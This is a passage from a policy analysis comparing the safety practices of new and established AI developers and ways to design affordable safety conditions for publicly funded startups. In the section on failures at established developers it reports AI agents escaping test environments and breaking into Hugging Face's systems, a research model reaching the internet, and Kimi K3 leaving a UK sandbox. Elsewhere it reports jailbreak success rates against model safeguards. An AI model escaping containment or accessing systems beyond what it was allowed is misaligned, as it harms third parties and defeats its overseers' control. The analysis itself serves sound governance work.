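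Joe Lonsdale's complaint that people close to Anthropic and OpenAI fund such campaigns is a reason to check who pays each group. But safety campaigners publicly attacked Anthropic's draft within days, and Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive. The campaigners wanted evaluators to meet official standards and the government to have more power over the largest developers. Anthropic would have been among the first companies burdened by these changes.

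## Whether new developers are less safe than established ones

The weak-link argument assumes that entrants test and secure their models less well than incumbents do. Ratings and government tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. The youngest companies score worst on published safety work, and several newer developers' models do little to resist misuse. But there are large exceptions. The argument about theft also depends on how well developers protect model weights, and there is almost no public evidence on that.

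### What the AI Safety Index measures

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts, including the founder of the campaign group Encode, then graded the companies in each domain from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), weighing the domain's indicators as they saw fit. A company's score is the average of its domain grades.

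The table adds the year each company started. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them.

| Developer | Founded | Home | Published framework | Answered survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | UK (US-owned) | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
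| Meta | 2004 | US | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | No | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | China | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | US | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | No | No | 0.33 |

The three companies founded in 2023 have the three lowest scores, all Fs. This is what we would expect if the weak-link argument is right, although even Anthropic earned only a C+.

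The scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators, and it gives the reviewers more evidence they can give credit for.

Two of the domains show how much this could matter. In risk assessment, where reviewers rely mostly on companies' accounts of their own testing, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F and Google DeepMind got a C+. In current harms, which uses outside benchmarks and incident records, both Chinese companies got a C−, one step below Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. The current harms domain is also biased, against companies with more users, because a company with a billion users will face more lawsuits than one with a million.

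The index's biggest gap is the theft of model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index therefore doesn't help readers choose between the 2 percent and 20 percent risks of theft in the earlier invented example, for either Mistral or Anthropic.

It also covers only companies at or near the frontier, plus a few that it keeps for continuity or regional balance. Every young company in it has already raised a lot of money and trained a large model. A ten-person startup with a grant of computing time might be more careless than these companies, or it might have so little to protect that how careful it is hardly matters.

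### Published policies and actual practice

Whether a developer has published a safety framework is only weak evidence of how careful it is. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing a model. The institute also found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Z.ai has no published framework but scored higher than xAI, partly because it had some arrangements for responding to incidents and had built some safety research into its products.

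Z.ai also took a precaution in August 2026 that no document had committed it to. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it launched its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks is a short time to examine a model whose weights can't be recalled once they are released. Even so, a delay puts a company at some disadvantage when rivals release new models every few weeks.

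Chinese companies may publish less because the state already imposes binding rules on them. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to reduce the resulting bias. It still thought Z.ai's rating reflected Chinese regulation more than the company's own leadership on safety, and one reviewer described deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity".

Even if entrants fail to meet the incumbents' safety standards, those standards are not very high. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished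 only after a period of broad use inside the company.

### Developers with public backing

Mistral, whose investors include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, is the clearest case of a publicly backed developer with a poor safety record. It came last in the index. The Future of Life Institute calls this a "European dissonance" because the European Union leads in regulating AI. Mistral scored low partly because it has no published framework and did not answer the survey. But its models also did badly on outside safety benchmarks, which do not depend on what a company chooses to publish, and its leaders have repeatedly played down the risks of frontier AI.

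Other governments have backed developers that do publish safety policies. Canada committed up to C$240 million to Cohere in 2024, and Cohere issued its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework early the next year. Naver, which led one of the five teams that South Korea first picked for its national AI model programme in 2025, had published a safety framework in 2024. Neither company is among the world's leading developers, so second-tier firms can evidently write such a document. Publishing a framework does not ensure that a company follows it, as xAI's example suggests.

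Much less is known about Britain's Ineffable Intelligence, the other Korean teams, and Sarvam, which India supports with computing time. The index covers none of them, and the main American and British government evaluations of newer developers have been of Chinese companies. A government that wanted to know how careful these developers are would have to ask them or test their models. Publishing little about safety is also weaker evidence of carelessness for a startup as young as Ineffable than for Mistral, which has been releasing models since 2023, because a company with no powerful model yet has little to evaluate and few dangerous capabilities to write a policy about.

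### Government tests of newer developers' models

Government testers can examine how a model behaves without relying on the developer's paperwork. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) do most of this work.

The starkest result is from September 2025, when CAISI tested models from DeepSeek. The company's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

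Later evaluations suggest that safeguards on newer Chinese models are still weak, though some are weaker than others. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), reported in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but only a few more attempts were usually needed to get past the refusal.

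The UK and US governments jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into simulated systems, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full strength, so the test did not compare Kimi K3's safeguards with theirs.

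These tests also give a reason not to rely on developers' own results. DeepSeek reported figures that put V4-Pro level with American models about two months old. When CAISI tested it in April 2026, partly on problems that no developer had seen, it performed like a model about eight months old. Both sets of results measured ability, not safety, but a developer that chooses its own safety tests could likewise choose flattering ones.

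Some established developers also fail such tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, and that protection varied between companies. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. xAI is a young company, but Google is one of the oldest and richest in the industry.

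### What Moonshot removed from its model

Moonshot, founded in 2023, is the best example of a new developer that has acted on safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's initial training text and from its later training exercises. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

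To measure the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both tried to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. On the same test, the original Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

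Filtering removed less than 10 of the 57 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. K3.1 Pro is still much more useful than K3 to someone who wants help with hacking. But it scored below a rival's open model when it could have scored above it, so Moonshot did roughly what it had promised.

Filtering suits open-weight models because it does not depend on controlling the user. Someone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, but adding knowledge the model never acquired takes data and skill. The filtering did not leave K3.1 Pro weak at ordinary programming. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent.

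Moonshot may have had other motives. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, and Washington was already pressuring the company over its use of American chips. For a government considering safety conditions, the motive matters less than the fact that a three-year-old company did the work and still had a competitive product.

### Failures at established developers

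In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) cites the episode as evidence that closed models are not inherently safer than open ones. That seems right about containment, at least, because keeping a model's weights private does not keep an agent inside its test environment.

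OpenAI had another problem in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Kimi K3, a model from the newer developer Moonshot, was involved in a similar incident. According to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), the model reached the internet from a misconfigured British test environment and caused no direct harm. The testers, not Moonshot, were responsible for that environment, so the incident is stronger evidence of how hard containment is than of Moonshot's standards.

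Counting such incidents is a poor way to rank developers. Incumbents run more tests on more powerful models and publish more about what goes wrong. A startup that does not monitor its agents will have nothing to report. OpenAI could also afford to stop for eleven days, while a startup with one product and a few months of cash might be more tempted to carry on.

Still, these failures weaken an often unstated premise of the weak-link argument, that the existing developers are a safe baseline. If their risk is higher than people assume, an ordinary newcomer makes less difference to the total risk, and a condition that binds only the newcomer is harder to justify.

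### Size, age, country or open release

Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically, but comparing pairs of them suggests that size explains the scores poorly. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. That is a small fraction of the value of Alibaba's parent group, yet the two companies' scores differ by 0.01. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world but scored half as much as Anthropic. Money evidently does not produce safety work by itself, though a lack of money could still prevent it. The index includes no company small enough to test this.

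A company's age seems an unreliable proxy for its carelessness. Three companies founded in 2023 received failing grades, but among the other four American-owned developers, younger companies score higher. Anthropic is the youngest and scores highest, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai is two years older than Anthropic and has a third of its score. Anthropic was itself a new entrant five years before this edition.

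The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Some of this gap probably reflects different disclosure habits. The United States, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade.

Open release explains the results on misuse better than any of these. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer withdraw the model. It also can't watch for abuse or block users, as UK AISI points out. NIST adds that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Since many newer developers publish their weights to win users from better-known rivals, a comparison of new and established developers is partly a comparison of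 open and closed models.

Open release does not fully explain the differences in safety between developers. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, but its safeguards still failed FAR.AI's test. Meta published a safety framework even though it had built much of its strategy on open models, so openness does not excuse Mistral or DeepSeek from doing the same. Even among open developers, Moonshot filtered its training data and Z.ai delayed its release. Much of the variation seems to depend on what each company's leaders care about, which a grant officer cannot infer from the company's age.

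### How capability changes the possible harm

A careless developer can do more damage with a better model. In July 2026, newer developers' models were still some way behind at hacking. A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models did so on about 20.

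The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completed the attack there might still fail against a well-guarded company. Such a model would be more of a threat to small organisations with poor security.

The lag is also short. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One month after the Kimi K3 tests, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether the new model could build a complete attack on a known browser flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had refused to release publicly because it was too dangerous. Anthropic sells closed models and gains when people worry about open ones, but the American and British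 figures already pointed in the same direction.

Comparing an entrant with the frontier can understate the danger, because misuse depends on the best model that somebody can run without supervision, and a developer behind the frontier can supply it. Criminals cannot freely use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic and OpenAI guard their public models with safeguards that held in at least one serious test. Lower prices can also add to the danger. A long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro also got less far.

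By the same reasoning, most publicly supported startups seem less dangerous. Anyone can already download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a weaker general-purpose model adds little danger, and even the largest British grant is unlikely on its own to enable a startup to build a stronger one. Specialised models, such as those that design microbes, are an exception.

If a new developer overtakes the best open models and keeps its weights private, the public will depend on that developer's internal security, the one practice that none of these ratings or evaluations measures.

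## Ways to design conditions that small developers can meet

A government can make safety conditions cheaper for startups by exempting some companies, phasing in requirements, paying for compliance, or waiting until compliance costs less. Some of these designs sacrifice security to help new developers enter, while others mainly shift the cost to the government.

### Exempting small companies

California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. That figure includes the revenue of companies under common control, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it, such as its supported languages and intended uses. The company must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading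 statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks or describe how it protects unreleased weights.

Lighter conditions for developers with low revenue help entrants a great deal, because the remaining paperwork might take only a few hours and officials can check revenue from company accounts. But the damage from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, not on how much its developer earns. CSIS likewise says that a defence supplier's small size does not reduce the harm when someone steals weapons data from it.

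A revenue exemption can therefore readmit developers with weak safeguards. A newcomer could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model before it had sold anything, and still count as small under SB 53. It would not have to report a theft of its weights unless the theft had led to death, injury or a catastrophe. California's legislators warn in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year thereafter. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

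The European Union makes narrower allowances for small companies. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets them write less detailed reports and put one board member in charge of risk oversight instead of a committee. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluations. None of these allowances lowers the standard for testing a model or guarding its weights, so they do not leave a powerful model unprotected. But they save startups less money than California's exemption does, since testing and security usually cost more than paperwork.

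Regulators also have a practical reason to exempt small firms. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that a measure that decentralises AI may make enforcement harder, and an agency with few inspectors might prefer to watch a few large companies. This reason is weaker for a fund that supports dozens of startups, because it already has a contract with each one.

### Thresholds based on computing power

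A rule can instead apply to any developer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations. The table converts three such thresholds into processor time, using the earlier assumptions about Nvidia's H100 and a price of $2.50 an hour.

| Training operations | What the threshold triggers | GPU-hours needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The EU may count the model as general-purpose | 69,000 | $174,000 |
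| 10^25 | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk | 6.9 million | $17.4 million |
| 10^26 | SB 53 counts the model as a frontier model | 69 million | $174 million |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the basic duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can plan for the duties. The threshold also tends to spare companies that could not afford to comply. But a threshold copied from these laws might exempt almost everyone who receives public support. The largest grant in Britain's open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

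A fixed threshold can also reach more small companies over time, because better processors make the same amount of computation cheaper. David Sacks raised this objection to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which set its threshold at 10^25 operations. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The criticism is fair if nobody updates the threshold, since many startups with venture funding could already pay for a $17 million training run. California's failed bill SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

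Raising the cost threshold would not bring in dangerous models that are cheap to train. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the $6 million that Abiri gives for DeepSeek's January 2025 model would pay for about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier note that reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and ability. Some newer proposals would therefore use a company's total spending on AI research or computing as the test. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover a rich newcomer with no sales.

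SB 53 also covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a small model that designs microbes, however dangerous that model is. A startup that adapts someone else's open model seems to be exempt too, because the law counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing.

### Thresholds based on capability

The European code exempts developers from protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As noted earlier, thieves gain little from stealing such a model. The exemption would cover most startups that now receive public computing time.

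A developer whose model passes that test has to guard its weights against attackers including a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The duty ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, and it can end when a better open model appears. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as the British government's testers estimated for hacking, a startup at the frontier might need this protection for less than a year per model.

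The disadvantage is that a developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be before training it, and a thief could copy the weights before the test results arrive. The comparison is also ambiguous for specialised models, since a model that designs microbes could be worse than a free chatbot at everything else. A fund that adopted the European test would do better to compare models on each danger separately.

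| Invented developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than 10^25 operations | More capable than any open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup adapting an open chatbot | No | No | No |
| Rich newcomer with a frontier model and no sales | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low-cost developer just ahead of the best open model | No | No | Yes |
| Startup with a small microbe-design model | No | No | Only at designing microbes |

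Another exemption in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* helps entrants less. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing three models at once. If Anthropic shows that the largest, Opus, is safe and protects the two smaller models in a similar way, it has little left to do for those two.

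A new company has no earlier model of its own to compare with. It could use another developer's model as the comparison only if it had all the information needed for a full risk assessment of that model, which published weights alone don't provide. A government could reduce this disadvantage by publishing a full assessment of one good open model.

### Duties that grow with each stage of support

A funder can require little with the first grant and more with each later one. The European code similarly lets developers strengthen their security as a model becomes more capable. They may also run quick automated tests during development and leave the full assessment until shortly before release.

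A public fund could phase in its safety conditions as a startup grows. A British fund, for example, might require only strong logins from a startup receiving 20,000 GPU-hours, an outside security check before it receives 500,000, and tests for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. The startup would then face the larger bills when it had more money and a model worth stealing. If it failed to meet a condition, the fund could withhold the next grant, which is easier than recovering money already spent.

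Staging the conditions leaves early models less well protected, and a startup that finds private investors can give up public support before the stricter duties begin. A startup may also find its systems hard to secure later. The first stage should therefore include measures that are cheap early on and hard to add later, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a list of every copy, both of which are in the European code.

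Delays are another danger. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a startup had to stop work for that long at each of three stages, it would lose about three months, so the fund should let it continue development during evaluations.

### Paying for compliance with grants or loans

The simplest way to protect a startup's net support is to add the cost of compliance to the grant. CSIS reports that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already let their grants for manufacturers or defence suppliers cover CMMC work. The Pentagon, by contrast, declined when companies asked it to state that it would reimburse the cost of renewing a certificate. Suppliers with fixed-price contracts had to estimate their compliance costs and include them in future bids.

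Grants like these need not cost much. The 8 million GPU-hours in the open access call are worth $20 million at $2.50 an hour, so an extra 10 percent for compliance would cost $2 million. Without extra money, the government could fund the grants by offering about 9 percent less computing time.

Reimbursing all of a startup's security costs does not weaken security in principle, but it gives the startup little reason to look for a cheaper auditor. The startup may also claim ordinary office equipment as a security expense. A fixed sum paid in advance avoids both problems, and the startup doesn't have to find the cash first. However, it also gives the startup an incentive to do the work badly and keep the difference, so the fund has to check the result.

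CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for the one-off costs of a first CMMC certificate. Firms could repay them through their contract rates, or the government could forgive loans to firms that met performance targets. At 6 percent interest, a loan for the $102,000 assessment would cost about $1,130 a month, and one for the full $594,000 about $6,600. The hypothetical ten-person startup spends $208,000 a month, so it could probably afford either loan.

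However, a loan spreads the cost without reducing it. Certificates last three years, so a firm would still be repaying the loan for its first certificate when its third renewal was due. Loans suit a defence supplier with regular sales better than an AI startup that may have no revenue for years. Forgiving the debt once a startup passed its security check would help more, because the loan would then become a grant.

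### One approval for several programmes

A startup that applies to several programmes should be able to use the same assessment for all of them. If three programmes each required a separate $102,000 assessment, accepting a single one would save the startup $204,000. FedRAMP already takes this approach for cloud services.

Similarly, SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard for incident reports if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard does not have to report to California as well, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard.

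This could be done more widely. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Startups can also get help with the documents. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a free template for a safety framework. The template draws mainly on the European code, though METR warns that it may not fully satisfy the code. To help small and medium-sized firms in particular, Britain's technology department, DSIT, has produced a guide to its code of practice on AI security.

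When programmes accept each other's approvals and one approves a careless startup, the others repeat its mistake, and companies will look for the easiest assessor. A certificate may also not cover what a fund needs to know, so the fund could accept another programme's check of a company's network and still require its own test of the model.

California may eventually make assessors easier to compare. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the state has created a system for certifying independent AI auditors. The full register is not due until January 2029, which is too late to help startups receiving grants now.

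### Waiting until AI makes compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", clauses under which some duties would begin only when AI can do the compliance work for less than a set price. Such a trigger is meant to limit what any company pays for compliance, while compute thresholds are meant to confine those costs to rich companies.

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make an untrained person at least 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. Experts now have to do much of that testing by hand. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met these requirements:

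- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- Every company under the law can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a clear summary that a person can review.

The Secretary would have wide discretion. An administration that disliked the law could delay the finding, while one that liked it could accept a vendor's optimistic price. The $10,000 also leaves out the time that a startup's engineers spend preparing the model and dealing with the result. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it would be hard to measure how much AI reduces costs, and harder to predict what companies would save.

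The accuracy requirement may be even harder to check. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 of them with no misses. Probably fewer than 300 independently built models of this kind exist. Officials could make many variants of a few models, but a test that worked on one variant would probably work on its relatives, so the result would be weaker evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier also mention the risk that someone could use the automated test as a training signal to make a model better at engineering pathogens. This is a particular concern because every regulated company must be able to buy the test.

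The duty does not apply until the trigger is met, and O'Keefe and Frazier accept that dangerous models could arrive before the tools that make testing cheap. Automation also cannot reduce every burden. If a rule made developers wait six months before publishing weights, better AI would not shorten the wait.

Governments have more often delayed duties until a fixed date. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 postponed outside audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but lawmakers later dropped the audit requirement. The EU delayed enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026 and gave developers until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but it may arrive before there are enough assessors,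 as it would have with CMMC.

A public fund could combine the two by starting the duty when a cheap test becomes available or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If the date came first, the fund could pay any part of the test's cost above $10,000. The fund would also have better cost data than the Commerce Department because it could ask recipients for their invoices, and it could publish the typical bill after each round. Basic security requirements could start immediately, since even a small startup can already encrypt its files.

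### What a 10 percent cap would buy

A funder could also promise to cap a startup's compliance costs at 10 percent of its grant. In the open access call, the cap would range from $12,500 on the smallest grant ($125,000) to $350,000 on the largest ($3.5 million).

The table shows one way to spend each sum, assuming labour costs $100 an hour and computing costs $2.50 per GPU-hour. The price of the outside assessment comes from CMMC, and the hours are illustrative.

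| Safety work | Cost | Under the $12,500 cap | Under the $350,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in METR's template (40 hours) | $4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong logins, encrypted weights and a list of copies (60 hours) | $6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Testing the model with stored questions (15 hours and 400 GPU-hours) | $2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Outside security assessment, including preparation | $102,000 | No | Yes |
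| Four full evaluations, each by two people for 20 working days | $128,000 | No | Yes |
| Further security work (1,075 hours) | $107,500 | No | Yes |

The four evaluations would cover the risks that the European code requires every developer in its scope to examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Good evaluators may cost more than $100 an hour. At $200 an hour, the larger sum would pay for three evaluations and leave about $43,500 for further security work.

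The smaller sum buys useful precautions but no independent check. The CMMC assessor's fee alone, about $31,000, is more than twice the cap. The full $102,000 assessment fits under the cap only if the grant is at least 408,000 GPU-hours. Cosine's award of 500,000 GPU-hours would be large enough, with a cap of $125,000. Meeting the SBA's maximum of $594,000 would require a grant of almost $6 million, more than the call offers.

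The cap's main weakness is that a small grant can pay for a dangerous model. A startup training a microbe-design model on 50,000 GPU-hours might need a full biology evaluation, which would cost $32,000 on these assumptions. The fund could refuse the grant or cover the $19,500 above the cap. Covering the excess for ten such startups would cost $195,000, about 1 percent of the value of the computing time in the call.
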